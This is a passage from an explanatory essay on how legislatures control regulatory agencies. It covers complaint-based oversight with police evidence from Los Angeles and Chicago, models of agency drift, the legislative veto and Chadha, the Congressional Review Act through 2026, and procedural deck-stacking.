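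The calculation above treats every violation as equally likely to cause a complaint. In *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) study what happens when outsiders supply more information about some things than others. They argue that the legislature's rules for controlling the agency become lopsided too, which introduces bias and inconsistency into regulation. In *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998) argue that the same happens when the signals are coarse and the overseer's tools are simple compared with the agency's decisions.

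For example, suppose a committee learns about the kitchen inspectorate only from news of food poisoning, and can respond only by cutting its budget. Even if every report is true, the committee can't tell a careless inspection from a careful one followed by bad luck. Inspectors would have good reason to be harsh with a restaurant next to a television studio and lenient with an equally dirty one in a remote town. They would also close kitchens on weak evidence, since an unnecessary closure never makes the news.

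The economist Canice Prendergast described a related bias in a 2003 analysis of agencies that provide services. In Cameron and Gordon's summary, an agency's clients behave like students who complain to a teaching assistant about an unexpectedly low grade but keep quiet about an unexpectedly high one. A client who is refused a benefit complains, rightly or wrongly, while a client who receives one by mistake does not. So even if every complaint is accurate, the overseer learns only about wrongful refusals. An official who wants to avoid complaints can reduce them by approving more requests.

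### Los Angeles: more complaints investigated, fewer arrests

Some of the best evidence on how officials respond to complaints comes from the police. The overseer there is a police department or a city agency, so applying the results to a legislature is an inference. But police officers have the same two kinds of client: suspects, who may object to what an officer did, and victims, who may object to what an officer failed to do.

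The Rampart scandal began in 1997, when it emerged that officers in an anti-gang squad of the Los Angeles Police Department had committed crimes including a bank robbery and the theft of cocaine from an evidence room. After the scandal, the department decided in 1998 that its Internal Affairs Division would take up every complaint. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998, and upheld complaints rose from 539 to 1,372. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct between 1992 and 1997 and dismissed 60 in 1998. It would not promote or transfer an officer while a complaint was open, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months.

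In November 2002, with thousands of cases waiting, the department began letting commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. It did not publicise the change. Upheld complaints fell from 5,105 in 2002 to 1,899 in 2005.

In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) used the two changes as a test. Arrests per reported crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002, then returned to their 1998 level by 2006. For the more serious crimes, the rate fell by 29% and recovered about half of that loss. The title is the officers' name for driving through a neighbourhood and waving instead of getting out of the car. In a 2003 survey, over 90% of officers agreed that the threat of complaints kept police from being proactive on the street.

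A change in crime across Los Angeles could have produced the same pattern, so Prendergast compared the city police with other agencies. The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department polices nearby areas, including some that the city police surround, and its complaint rules did not change. Its ratio of arrests to crimes varied by no more than 4% after 1998. Arrests by other agencies inside the city, such as the FBI and the California Highway Patrol, did not follow the pattern either. A change in police behaviour is therefore the most likely explanation. The size of the effect is less certain. When Prendergast compared individual stations in the two departments, the arrest ratio for serious crimes fell by an average of about 26% from 1999 to 2002, or 12% after giving more weight to common crimes. The arrest data also start only in 1997, so there is little data from before the first change.

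Prendergast argues that the reform gave suspects more influence over officers but gave victims hardly any. A suspect knows whether an officer used force, but a burglary victim rarely knows whether an officer seriously tried to solve the crime, because the police make an arrest in only about a fifth of serious crimes anyway. In the first quarter of 2005, only 9 of the 71 complaints the department upheld for neglect of duty concerned a failure to investigate properly. Most concerned procedure, such as a miscounted sum of money. An officer who did less could therefore expect fewer complaints from suspects and hardly any more from victims.

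Fewer arrests do not necessarily mean worse policing. Officers' use of force, relative to serious crime, rose by about 35% after the department relaxed the rules, so the strict system may have prevented some abuse as well as some useful work. But homicides in the city rose by 49% from 1998 to 2002 while they stayed flat in the sheriff's areas. Prendergast qualifies this comparison because homicide trends in the two places already differed.

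Giving discretion back to commanders also had a drawback. An earlier paper, *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* (Prendergast, 2001), described a choice between internal overseers who are biased against the public and external ones who make officials too afraid of an investigation. Los Angeles seems to have tried both. In the final quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, the department upheld 41 of 2,095 complaints of discrimination, racial profiling, unauthorised force and discourtesy, which mostly came from the public. It upheld more than 80% of the kinds of complaints that its own supervisors typically made, such as those about avoidable car collisions. It had upheld 159 complaints of discourtesy in the first half of 2002, compared with 33 in those three later quarters. Officers may have become more polite, but probably not enough to explain the drop. The share of complaints that investigators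 uphold is thus a poor measure of how many are true.

### Chicago: less misconduct without a retreat

The Los Angeles reform followed a scandal. Apart from any change in the rules, a scandal may make officers feel that the public has turned on them and lead residents to stop cooperating with the police. Ba and Rivera (2019), in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, therefore looked for times when Chicago officers had reason to expect closer scrutiny but the public was not angry. They identified these times from memos that the police union sent to its members. One memo, sent in August 2014, followed a lawsuit that had opened lists of past complaints to the public.

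Ba and Rivera tested whether complaints, crime and police effort changed abruptly when the memos went out, and also compared Chicago with an artificial control built from other data. Serious complaints fell significantly, with no effect on crime or effort, but after a major scandal both complaints and crime rose. *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (Rivera 2023), which includes a version of this joint work, traces the quiet events to two unexpected court rulings and adds that officers made fewer stops and used less force after the scandal. Complaints could have fallen in the quiet periods because people reported less misconduct, not because officers committed less, but this seems unlikely because the public barely noticed the rulings.

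Other research on Chicago reached similar results. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach, whose abstract appears in Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, found strong evidence that officers committed less misconduct after investigators upheld an allegation against them, and no sign that these officers had disengaged from their work. Jordan and Kim (2025), in *Strengthening police oversight*, used the fact that Chicago assigns complaints almost at random to supervising investigators, some of whom open many more full investigations than others. Officers whose cases went to the more active supervisors received fewer new complaints over the next three months. In the 2022 version of the paper, they report that these officers also made more arrests before a scandal, but that the effect on arrests reversed afterwards.

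### Do the two cities conflict?

Public outrage may explain the retreat in Los Angeles, which would reconcile the results. Devi and Fryer's study of federal investigations of police departments supports this explanation (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Policing the Police*, 2020). Investigations that did not follow a "viral" incident of deadly force reduced homicide and total crime on average. All those that did follow one were associated with large increases in both, including an estimated total of almost 900 extra homicides. In Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced.

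But outrage does not completely explain what happened in Los Angeles. Arrests began to recover when the department relaxed its complaint rules in late 2002, a change the public did not know about. The federal court settlement that followed the scandal was still in force. Fading anger might also have produced a recovery, but the timing fits the rule change better.

The changes in the two cities also differed. In Los Angeles, any complaint, however weak, could hold up an officer's career for most of a year, and the number of dismissals had multiplied. In Chicago, the memos warned officers that their records might attract more attention. Prendergast's model allows for both results. In the model, a moderate increase in suspects' influence makes an officer stop using excessive force, while a large increase makes the officer stop engaging with suspects at all. This is a plausible explanation for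 the difference between the cities, but because the model allows for either outcome, each gives it only limited support.

Timing is another possible difference. Arrests in Los Angeles barely changed in the first year of the new rules and fell sharply only in 2000, after officers had seen complaints harm their colleagues' careers. A study that tests for a sudden change around the date of a memo could miss such a slow response.

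The findings seem compatible. Complaints can reduce misconduct without making officials withdraw, at least when an accusation alone does the official little harm. The evidence that complaints cause withdrawal is strongest where the overseer investigated every complaint and hardly anyone could complain about inaction. With only two cities studied closely, it's hard to say when complaints will reduce misconduct and when they will make officials withdraw.

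### Who never complains?

In the earlier calculation, sentinels missed 50 of the 500 violations. Suppose instead that half of the violations harm people who never complain. The overseer now receives 1,175 complaints rather than 1,400 and misses 275 violations. If it judges the agency by the number of complaints, it will think the agency has improved.

Some people stay silent because they have no organisation behind them. In Bawn's version of the model, an organised group understands the agency's proposal and has a reputation to protect. An unorganised group must first spend resources to find out what the proposal would do, and even then the legislature has less reason to believe it because it has no reputation to lose. Consumers and people who live near a polluter are typically in this position.

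Others don't know that they have been harmed. The burglary victims in Los Angeles could not see what the police had failed to do, and diners cannot see into a kitchen. Where an agency's work is secret, almost everyone it affects may be unaware of what it has done.

The effort of complaining also deters people. In Chicago, people had to sign a sworn statement in person at a single office before their complaints against the police could be investigated. In December 2011 the office moved about five miles, which made the journey longer for some people and shorter for others. Ba (2020), in *Going the Extra Mile*, compared how often people signed before and after the move, using 6,763 civilian complaints from January 2011 to July 2014. The records did not include home addresses, so Ba measured the distance to the office from where each incident occurred.

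On average, 46% of complainants signed. Having to travel an extra 3.6 miles reduced the chance of a signature by 6% for serious allegations, such as excessive force or an illegal search. For complaints that the police had failed to help, it reduced the chance by 16%, and by 40% among Black complainants. The journey filtered out less serious complaints, which an overseer worried about false alarms might want, but it mainly deterred people who had asked the police for help. Their complaints were the only check on officers who did too little. The police also used force more often in non-white areas that were farther from the office. Ba concludes that places that were harder to monitor got more aggressive policing.

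Ba also estimated how much travel time people would give up to complete a complaint. Black complainants would give up about twice as much as others, yet investigators upheld 2.7% of their allegations of constitutional violations, compared with 11.1% for Hispanic complainants and 30.4% for white ones. This conflicts with the signalling model, in which giving something up to complain should make a person's case more believable.

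Fear is harder to measure, because people who are too frightened to complain leave no record. Ba suggests that people in Hispanic neighbourhoods may avoid complaining for fear of exposing relatives or friends to the immigration authorities. In a survey of 152 people who had complained about the Los Angeles police between 1997 and 1999, a quarter said they had felt intimidated and discouraged from complaining, even though they went ahead. Such fears may be reasonable. *Complaints about Police Misconduct Have Adverse Effects for Black Civilians* compared monthly changes in complaints with monthly changes in police stops in New York. After Black civilians filed more complaints, the police stopped more Black civilians. This association doesn't prove retaliation, but residents who noticed it might well decide not to complain.

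Prendergast proposed making it easier for victims in Los Angeles to trigger an investigation. Because victims often cannot recognise neglect, the proposal also included checking a random sample of unsolved cases. This check would be a form of police-patrol oversight, and it would not depend on anyone knowing enough, or being brave enough, to complain.

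## Why is it hard to undo what an agency has already done?

Even when a complaint is true and everyone believes it, legislators still have to change what the agency has done. McCubbins and colleagues argue that legislators may be unable to do so even if they see every violation. Once the agency has acted, its policy becomes the status quo and stays in force until another law replaces it. By then, some members of the coalition that made the original bargain may prefer the agency's policy.

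### The model in numbers

Suppose the kitchen inspectorate's strictness is measured from 0 to 100 and is currently 10. The House wants 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70. Each wants a policy as close as possible to its own ideal, and each can block a new law.

All three want stricter inspections, but the House won't go beyond 50, because 50 is as far from its ideal as 10 is. They also won't settle below 30, since all three would gain by going higher. Any deal therefore lies between 30 and 50, and the exact point depends on bargaining. A president who can credibly threaten to veto a weak bill and wait for a stronger one will get something close to 50. Suppose they agree on 45.

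The inspectorate then implements 60. The House and the Senate would rather have 45, but the president prefers 60 and vetoes any law to restore the bargain. If the inspectorate implements 90 instead, all three want a correction. But the president refuses anything below 50, because 50 is as far from 70 as 90 is. The new law will fall between 50 and 70, so the agency has still moved policy in its own direction.

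The same arithmetic gives the result for other policies.

| Policy the agency implements | Where a new law could fall | Can the coalition get back to 45? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (it changes nothing) | 30 to 50 | Possibly |
| 20 | 30 to 40 | No |
| 35 | Nowhere: the House blocks a return to 45 | No |
| 60 | Nowhere: the president blocks a return to 45 | No |
| 90 | 50 to 70 | No |
| 100 | 40 to 70 | Possibly |

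If an agency ignores the new law, Congress and the president can still make any of the deals originally open to them. Extreme overreach is also easier to correct than moderate overreach, because if the agency sets policy at 100, the president would accept a law as low as 40. Officials who want 90 and understand the model would choose 70, the strictest policy that Congress and the president could not agree to change.

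The problem can arise even without a presidential veto. McCubbins and colleagues also describe a three-member legislature that decides two issues at once by majority vote. One member acts as the committee and makes all the proposals. This member passes a law with one colleague's support, but the agency implements something else. The best bill the committee member can then pass relies on the other colleague's vote, and it leaves both members of the original majority worse off than their original law did.

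Any member of the coalition might lose from drift, so all of them have a reason to limit it in advance. They also have a reason to limit each other, because once the law has passed, the president would gladly help the inspectorate move to 60 and the House would gladly help it move to 35. Much of this effort would cancel out. Fire alarms also work less well, because an agency has little to fear from a complaint if it knows that its overseers can't agree on a response.

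### What the model leaves out

In the model, the agency acts once and the politicians respond once. McCubbins and colleagues note only that repeated dealings can produce more complicated patterns. A president who gains from one agency's drift this year might expect to lose from another's next year, and so agree to help restore bargains in general. An agency that needs a new budget every year also has more at stake than one policy. But repeated dealings would also let the agency learn how far it can go.

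The model also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else wants. An official who aims for 70 and misjudges the president may go too far and provoke a correction, so uncertainty probably makes agencies more cautious.

For simplicity, the example also leaves out Congress's power to override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. Suppose the last senator needed for an override wants 55, and enough House members would go along. That senator would support a move from 60 to anything between 50 and 60, but not to 45. The possibility of an override would make the agency less secure, but wouldn't necessarily restore the bargain.

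The president can also dismiss the heads of many agencies and issue executive orders without a vote in Congress. If the inspectorate drifted to 35, the House would block a corrective law, but the president could replace the chief inspector with someone willing to go to 60, and Congress could not then reverse the move. The president can therefore use dismissals to correct drift in one direction quickly, but also to cause drift in the other easily. For this reason, McCubbins and colleagues expect Congress to care more than the president about an agency's structure and procedures.

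### Clean air, 1970 to 1977

McCubbins and colleagues apply the model to US air pollution law. In 1970 Congress told the EPA to set national standards for air quality and the states to write plans for meeting them. In much of the country the air was already cleaner than the standards required. The EPA decided that Congress had not meant to keep it that clean, so a state could let its air get dirtier as long as it still met the national standard.

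The Sierra Club sued, and in 1972 a federal district court ordered the EPA to reject state plans that did not prevent "significant deterioration" of clean air. The Supreme Court split evenly the next year, which left the ruling in place. In 1974 the EPA issued rules that sorted clean areas into three classes. In the strictest class, almost any worsening counted as significant. The middle class allowed moderate growth, and in the most permissive class air quality could decline to the national standard. Companies that wanted to build any of nineteen kinds of large plant had to get approval first and install the best available pollution controls.

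McCubbins and colleagues doubt that Congress intended any of this. The judge relied on five items of legislative history, but by their count only one came from Congress before the 1970 law passed. It was a Senate committee report, which they read as a call for better pollution controls, not a ban on dirtier air. They also argue that if Congress had already chosen the policy in 1970, it should not have needed five years of debate to write it into law.

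The ruling protected existing factories and the regions that depended on them. New plants can usually control pollution more cheaply than old ones, because engineers can design the equipment in from the start. Strict air rules in industrial cities might therefore have encouraged companies to build in places with clean air, and the ruling made that harder. In 1977, 22 of the 43 members of the House committee responsible for the Act came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest, while nine of the 15 members of the Senate committee came from largely rural states. In the model's terms, the court had moved policy towards the House. The Nixon administration proposed an amendment to remove the requirement, but Congress did not adopt it.

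In 1976 the House passed a bill that limited increases in every pollutant with a national standard. The Senate's version covered only sulphur oxides and particulates and allowed more exemptions. Negotiators agreed on a compromise, but the Senate failed to reach a final vote on the last day of the session. Congress passed a similar bill in 1977, and its provisions on clean areas differed little from the EPA's 1974 rules. Neither chamber could change the policy much without the other's consent. Congress also required the EPA to keep fuller records and give clearer reasons for its rules. McCubbins and colleagues interpret these procedural changes as protection against further surprises.

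The case illustrates the model well but is a weak test of it. A court moved the policy, and McCubbins and colleagues say the EPA had understood its mandate correctly. The model applies equally to courts, but the case does not show an agency getting away with disobedience. McCubbins and colleagues also infer the preferences of the House and the Senate partly from the same bills they use those preferences to explain.

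Another difficulty is that the Senate may not have wanted its 1970 bargain back. One amendment would have ruled out federal standards stricter than the national ones while a commission studied the subject. It lost by 74 votes to 17. Another would have suspended enforcement of the new policy until a year after the commission reported, and it lost by 59 to 23. If the Senate had wanted the bargain back, both amendments should have drawn more support. Perhaps senators expected the House to refuse, or perhaps many of them had come to like the court's policy. The second explanation fits the broader argument, since McCubbins and colleagues say that a new policy gains supporters once it is in force. But if it is correct, the failure to restore the bargain is poor evidence that the Senate wanted to restore it.

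Their main recommendation is to use procedures that slow the agency down, so that the overseer doesn't face a fait accompli, an action already in force when the overseer first learns of it. Congress has also looked for easier ways to reverse an agency's actions.

### The legislative veto

For about fifty years, Congress often delegated a power on the condition that it could cancel individual decisions without passing a law. The president had no say in this, and some statutes let one chamber do it alone.

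Such a veto would have changed the kitchen example. If inspections still stood at 10 when the inspectorate announced a rule raising them to 60, the House would cancel the rule, because it is 20 points from the old policy and would be 30 from the new one. It would let a rule of 45 stand. The inspectorate therefore can't go above 50, which was also the upper limit on the original deal. However, the veto does not guarantee 45, because both chambers would prefer even a rule of 20 to the old policy.

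In 1977 the House proposed a one-house veto over EPA rules, and the Senate refused. The Supreme Court ended one-house vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha, born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge found that he was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported, and suspended his deportation. The law allowed either chamber to overrule such decisions. In December 1975, a few days before the deadline, a House subcommittee chairman introduced a resolution against Chadha and five other people. He told the House that the committee had reviewed 340 cases and believed these six did not meet the legal requirements, particularly on hardship. Members had no printed copy of the resolution and passed it without debate or a recorded vote.

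The Court held that the House had in effect made law by changing Chadha's legal rights, which the Constitution allows only with a majority in both chambers and presentation to the president. The reasoning applied far beyond deportation. Justice Powell (1983), in *INS v. Chadha*, agreed with the result but was uneasy about the breadth of the ruling, since Congress had put such vetoes in hundreds of statutes and clearly considered them essential for controlling agencies. One of these vetoes, which Congress had adopted only in 1980, covered Federal Trade Commission rules.

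Justice White argued in dissent that a legislative veto left the constitutional balance intact, because policy still changed only when the House, the Senate and the president all agreed. The kitchen example supports this where the agency acts for the president, because the veto limits new rules to those that each chamber prefers to the old policy. But the case also shows the danger of making reversal so easy. The House ordered six people deported with hardly any scrutiny, after an official had heard evidence and decided that at least one of them should stay.

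### Appropriations riders

After *Chadha*, Congress could still use appropriations riders. A rider can forbid an agency from spending money on a particular case or investigation, which may stop a new policy before it takes effect. McCubbins and colleagues think riders work because a spending bill covers so many programmes. The president might veto a separate bill against the inspectorate's rule, and a senator might oppose one against another agency's rule, but both may accept a large bill that blocks all such rules.

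Riders are a limited remedy because the president must still sign the bill, and a ban on spending normally lasts only as long as the funding it applies to. A rider may also stop the inspectorate from enforcing a rule at 60 without making it enforce one at 45.

### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 created a faster way to cancel rules by law. Agencies must send their new rules to Congress, which then has 60 legislative days to use this procedure. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a resolution under the Act needs only a simple majority. If both chambers pass the resolution and the president signs it, the rule is void. The agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorises it. Courts have not settled how similar a rule must be to fall under this ban.

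The Congressional Review Act complies with the *Chadha* ruling by requiring that resolutions go to the president for signature, but a president who likes an agency's drift from its mandate can protect it with a veto. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 vetoed resolutions, 11 of them vetoed by President Biden in 2023 and 2024.

The Act is most useful just after a change of president, because rules issued near the end of one congressional session get a new 60-day period in the next. But Congress can only repeal a rule, not amend it. Suppose the inspectorate's rule at 60 replaced a policy of 10, and the new president wants 20. The House and the president would prefer to go back to 10, but a Senate that wants 50 would keep the rule. This is probably why the Act has mattered mainly when the new president's party also controlled both chambers.

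Congress used the Act successfully only once in the law's first twenty years, in 2001, to overturn a Clinton administration rule on workplace ergonomics. President Trump signed 16 resolutions in his first term, and Biden signed three in 2021. In 2025 Trump signed another 22, bringing his total to 38 of the 42 ever enacted, according to Ballotpedia (2025).

Agencies have learned to work around the Act. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, an article in The Regulatory Review (2026), describes how the Biden administration finished its most important rules early in 2024, before the vulnerable period began in August. Of the more than 100 major rules issued in that period and not tied to court settlements, Congress cancelled only two that the White House's regulatory office had reviewed. Richard Revesz, who wrote about this success, ran the office at the time. Groups that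 had sued to force agencies to act did worse. Five of the cancelled rules came out in the vulnerable period because of court deadlines these groups had won, and the agencies can no longer issue similar ones.

Thirteen of the 22 resolutions in 2025 followed the usual route. The other nine extended the Act to older decisions that agencies had not considered rules and so had never sent to Congress. Three of these decisions were waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal government's. Republicans passed the resolutions against them even though the GAO and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its procedures, had both concluded that the waivers were not rules. The other six decisions were federal land management plans, which the GAO did classify as rules. The 60 days then ran from the GAO's finding, even though one plan, for the National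 Petroleum Reserve in Alaska, dated from April 2022, according to The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026).

The expansion continued in April 2026, when Trump signed a resolution cancelling a 2023 order that had placed a 20-year ban on mineral leasing across about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate had passed the resolution 50 to 49 after setting aside an objection that the order did not qualify for the fast procedure, according to Legilist's voting history.

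In September, a federal judge blocked the EPA from having Congress review four more California waivers, which covered cars, trucks and garden equipment (Shepardson, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, 2026). The judge thought California was likely to win because the Congressional Review Act generally covers rules, not orders about a particular case (Mindock, *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*, 2026). But on 3 December the Senate voted 51–46 to cancel the EPA's approval of California's limits on pollution from ships in port (Incumbent, *H.J. Res. 210*, 2026). Governor Newsom condemned the vote, citing a federal court's finding that the administration had acted unlawfully in submitting the approval to Congress (Newsroom America, *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules*, 2026).

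Supporters see the wider use of the Act as democratic control. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argued that agencies should submit such decisions to Congress so that elected politicians answer for them (Brugger 2026, *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*). James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform replied that the Act is becoming a way to make law without facing a filibuster.

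The current majority's power to reverse an agency's decision is different from enforcing the original bargain. When Congress took over the regulation of car emissions from the states in 1967, it made an exception for California, and the waivers continued that arrangement. In 2025, Congress passed resolutions that cancelled three of those waivers without repealing the exception. Congress can therefore use an easy method of reversal to undo an earlier coalition's bargain as well as to protect it.

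Which party can use the Act still depends largely on the president. In June 2026 the Senate defeated a resolution by Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse to cancel the Trump administration's repeal of a mercury pollution rule (Davidson, 2026, *Senate upholds Trump's mercury rule repeal*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and may be able to pass such resolutions, but Trump can veto them.

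## How can procedures written in advance steer an agency's later decisions?

Legislators who can't count on reversing an agency's decisions have a reason to shape them in advance. The most direct way is to write the policy into the statute, and McCubbins and colleagues think this is the best solution when the enacting coalition can say exactly what it wants. When it can't, it usually still knows whose interests the agency should serve, and it can write procedures that give those people influence over decisions nobody has foreseen.

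McCubbins, Noll and Weingast had set out this idea in a 1987 article. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, they hypothesized that politicians write much of administrative law to keep control of policy, and that constituents and courts bear part of the cost of enforcing it. The later article distinguishes process (the rules for making and reviewing decisions) from structure (who holds the money and authority, and who can block a policy).

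### Whose evidence the agency needs

Procedures affect decisions partly by determining whose information an agency depends on. The burden of proof is the clearest case. When McCubbins and colleagues wrote in 1989, a US company had to prove a drug safe before selling it, but the government had to prove a chemical dangerous to keep it off the market. Suppose officials examine 100 products and the evidence shows that 20 are safe and 10 are dangerous, with the other 70 in doubt. With the same evidence, companies may sell 20 products under the drug rule and 90 under the chemical rule. The drug rule therefore helps people who worry about harm from new products, while the chemical rule helps manufacturers and gives them little reason to pay for research that might resolve the doubt.

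A legislature can also shift the burden of proof later. *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits* (Asimow, 1994) describes a model law for US states that lets a legislative committee object to an agency's rule. If the committee objects and someone then challenges the rule in court, the agency must prove that it had the authority to adopt the rule.

McCubbins and colleagues list standing and rules of evidence among these devices without working through an example, but the kitchen inspectorate suggests how they might work. If only restaurants that inspectors have fined can sue, inspectors risk a lawsuit only when they are too strict. Giving diners standing would make leniency risky too. If the inspectorate may rely only on laboratory results, the chains, which have their own laboratories, will supply much of its evidence. A rule that also admits sworn statements from cooks and waiters would help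 diners, because the staff know what happens between inspections.

A legislature can use funding to influence whose evidence reaches an agency. It can pay for poorly organised groups to take part in the agency's proceedings. It can also give the agency enough money to do its own research, so that officials don't have to rely on the studies that regulated companies choose to hand over. A large research budget mostly helps people who couldn't have paid for research themselves, but it also makes officials more independent of everyone, including the groups the legislative coalition meant to favour.

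Required hearings and strict judicial review tend to help groups with money and staff. A hearing with cross-examination gives every interested party a chance to attack the agency's evidence, but a family restaurant can't afford to send lawyers for three weeks, as a restaurant chain can. A demanding standard of review makes the agency gather more evidence before it acts, and an agency with little money will probably get that evidence from well-organised groups. A lenient standard, such as "arbitrary and capricious", lets the agency rely on them less.

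These devices make some policies more expensive than others without forbidding any. In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999), McNollgast (the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast) describe an agency that weighs how much it values a policy against the cost of adopting it and defending it in court. If the defence would cost too much, the agency may give up a policy that it could have defended successfully.

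Some invented numbers make this concrete. On the earlier scale of 0 to 100, the coalition agreed on a strictness of 45 and the inspectorate wants 60. Let the inspectorate's dissatisfaction with a policy *x* be (60 − *x*)², and let the cost of defending that policy be *k*(*x* − 45)², where *k* measures how demanding the procedures are. The inspectorate minimises the sum of the two by choosing

*x* = (60 + 45*k*) / (1 + *k*).

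With no procedures, *k* is 0 and the inspectorate chooses 60. It chooses 52.5 when *k* is 1 and 48 when *k* is 4, so tougher procedures move its choice closer to the bargain but never all the way there.

This calculation assumes that the bargain is the cheapest policy to defend. Suppose instead that only the restaurant chains can afford to challenge the inspectorate, and they want 30. The cost becomes *k*(*x* − 30)², and when *k* is 2 the inspectorate chooses 40, which is more lenient than the coalition intended. Procedures move an agency's decisions towards what is wanted by whichever groups can make those decisions expensive, so they protect the bargain only if the coalition has judged those groups correctly.

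### Delay as a control

Procedures also force an agency to act slowly and in public. McCubbins and colleagues illustrate this with formal rulemaking, which some statutes require instead of the less demanding notice and comment. The agency must announce that it is considering a change and ask for views. It often has to publish a provisional rule and ask again. It then holds a hearing much like a trial and must produce a record with substantial evidence for its conclusion and reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Each step gives politicians more time to intervene before the new policy is in place.

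The coalition's bargain is hard to restore once it is broken, but every member can agree to slow the agency down before anyone knows which way it will drift. The agency also can't easily line up supporters before it starts the procedure, because courts readily overturn decisions it made before weighing the evidence.

Lawyers and official commissions have long treated this slowness as a defect. In a Senate committee poll published in 1977, about 1,000 lawyers who regularly appeared before eight major federal commissions complained most often of "undue delay." McCubbins and colleagues point out that several official reports recommended simpler procedures, but none addressed why Congress and presidents kept ignoring the advice. They argue that delay is politically useful. This is plausible, although politicians may also have thought that streamlining procedures would win them few votes.

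Delay protects whatever policy is in force, which is not always the one the coalition agreed on. If the inspectorate has implemented a strictness of 45 and now wants 60, delay helps the coalition. But if the law has only just passed and strictness is still at 10, the same procedures delay the move to 45, and restaurants that fought the law gain from every extra month. McNollgast accept that the procedures in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) favour the status quo. Judicial review strengthens this effect by giving organised groups that failed to persuade the agency a second chance to block a change.

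### Mirroring, deck-stacking and autopilot

McCubbins and colleagues expect a coalition to design an agency so that it has the following features:

- **Mirroring:** the agency faces the same political pressures as the coalition did when it passed the law. Groups that took an active part in the debate over the law also get a place in the agency's proceedings, so that each can protect itself against drift.
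- **Deck-stacking:** among the groups that the policy significantly affects, the procedures favour those the coalition wanted to help.
- **Autopilot:** when the favoured groups change their views, the agency's policy changes with them, and Congress doesn't have to pass a new law.

Suppose diners' associations, restaurant chains and small restaurants all lobbied over the law that created the kitchen inspectorate, and the diners had the most support. The coalition that passed the law could mirror that debate by giving each group a seat on an advisory board. It could stack the deck for the diners by giving them a second seat and paying for their laboratory tests. If diners worried less about food poisoning and more about allergens ten years later, their representatives would press for allergen checks, and the inspectorate would start doing them without a new law.

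McCubbins and colleagues don't count such a change as disobedience. In their view, drift matters when it harms the constituents of someone in the coalition. If a favoured group dissolves or stops using its advantages, the policy may move away from what that group wanted, but no politician is likely to care. This view is reasonable if oversight is meant to serve constituents, but less reassuring if it is meant to keep an agency within its mandate. For example, if diners began to worry about blocked fire exits, the autopilot could lead the inspectorate into jurisdiction creep. The diners would be best placed to raise an alarm, but they would have asked for the change themselves.

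Mirroring gives opponents a voice and deck-stacking weakens it, so a researcher could explain almost any procedure afterwards as one or the other. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to predict how much influence the procedures should give each group before looking at them.

### Would opposed monitors work better?

Stacking the deck for one group means the legislature hears mostly from that group. Rui de Figueiredo, Pablo Spiller and Santiago Urbiztondo argued in 1999 that a principal who relies on interest groups to monitor an agency can do better with several groups with opposing interests.

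Suppose the inspectorate makes 100 wrong decisions a year, half too strict and half too lenient, and a legislator can act only on evidence. A restaurant association finds proof of 60% of each kind of mistake but reports only the decisions that are too strict, so the legislator learns of 30. A second restaurant association that searches independently and equally well would raise this to only 42, because it would mostly find the same mistakes. An equally capable diners' group that reports only decisions that are too lenient would instead raise it to 60. The legislator doesn't need either group to be fair, provided that someone can check the evidence.

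Monitors with opposing interests should also affect how inspectors behave. When only restaurants monitor them, inspectors can reduce complaints by being lenient, much as Los Angeles police officers could reduce complaints from suspects by making fewer arrests. Leniency no longer protects inspectors once diners monitor them too, because diners can complain about it.

But each extra group with a right to take part can also obstruct. The diners' opponents might demand another hearing or study, and a coalition that created the inspectorate to help diners would then lose some of the advantage it had built in. Legislators who know what they want, and fear only that the agency won't do it, may still prefer to favour their allies, while those who are unsure which rule would work have more to gain from hearing both sides. Kathleen Bawn described a related choice in a 1995 article. According to Wikisum's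 summary, a coalition can reduce its uncertainty about what the agency will do or about which regulation is best, but procedures that reduce one tend to increase the other.

### Fairness or control?

Lawyers usually explain the same procedures without reference to political control. Asimow argues that notice and comment is a good compromise between accuracy, efficiency and acceptability. People who know about a subject find out about a proposed rule and send in information, the agency avoids the expense of a trial, and those who dislike the result have at least had their say. The procedure also partly makes up for voters not electing agency heads. In McNollgast's summary, Jerry Mashaw, another legal scholar, pointed out that using procedure for control benefits private interests and politicians but makes agency decisions less flexible and more expensive.

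Asimow accepts that Congress sometimes stacks the deck when it writes special procedures for a particular agency, but knows of no sign of that purpose in the APA's legislative history or in the reports that led to the Act. This absence is stronger evidence against deck-stacking as a general theory of administrative law than against the claim that some statutes stack the deck. It isn't decisive even against the general theory, because politicians who wanted to protect their supporters would have had good reason to talk about fairness instead. McNollgast also quote the Senate Judiciary Committee's 1946 report, which lists "the effectuation of the declared policy of Congress" among the bill's aims. That aim concerns control of agencies, although it doesn't mention favoured groups.

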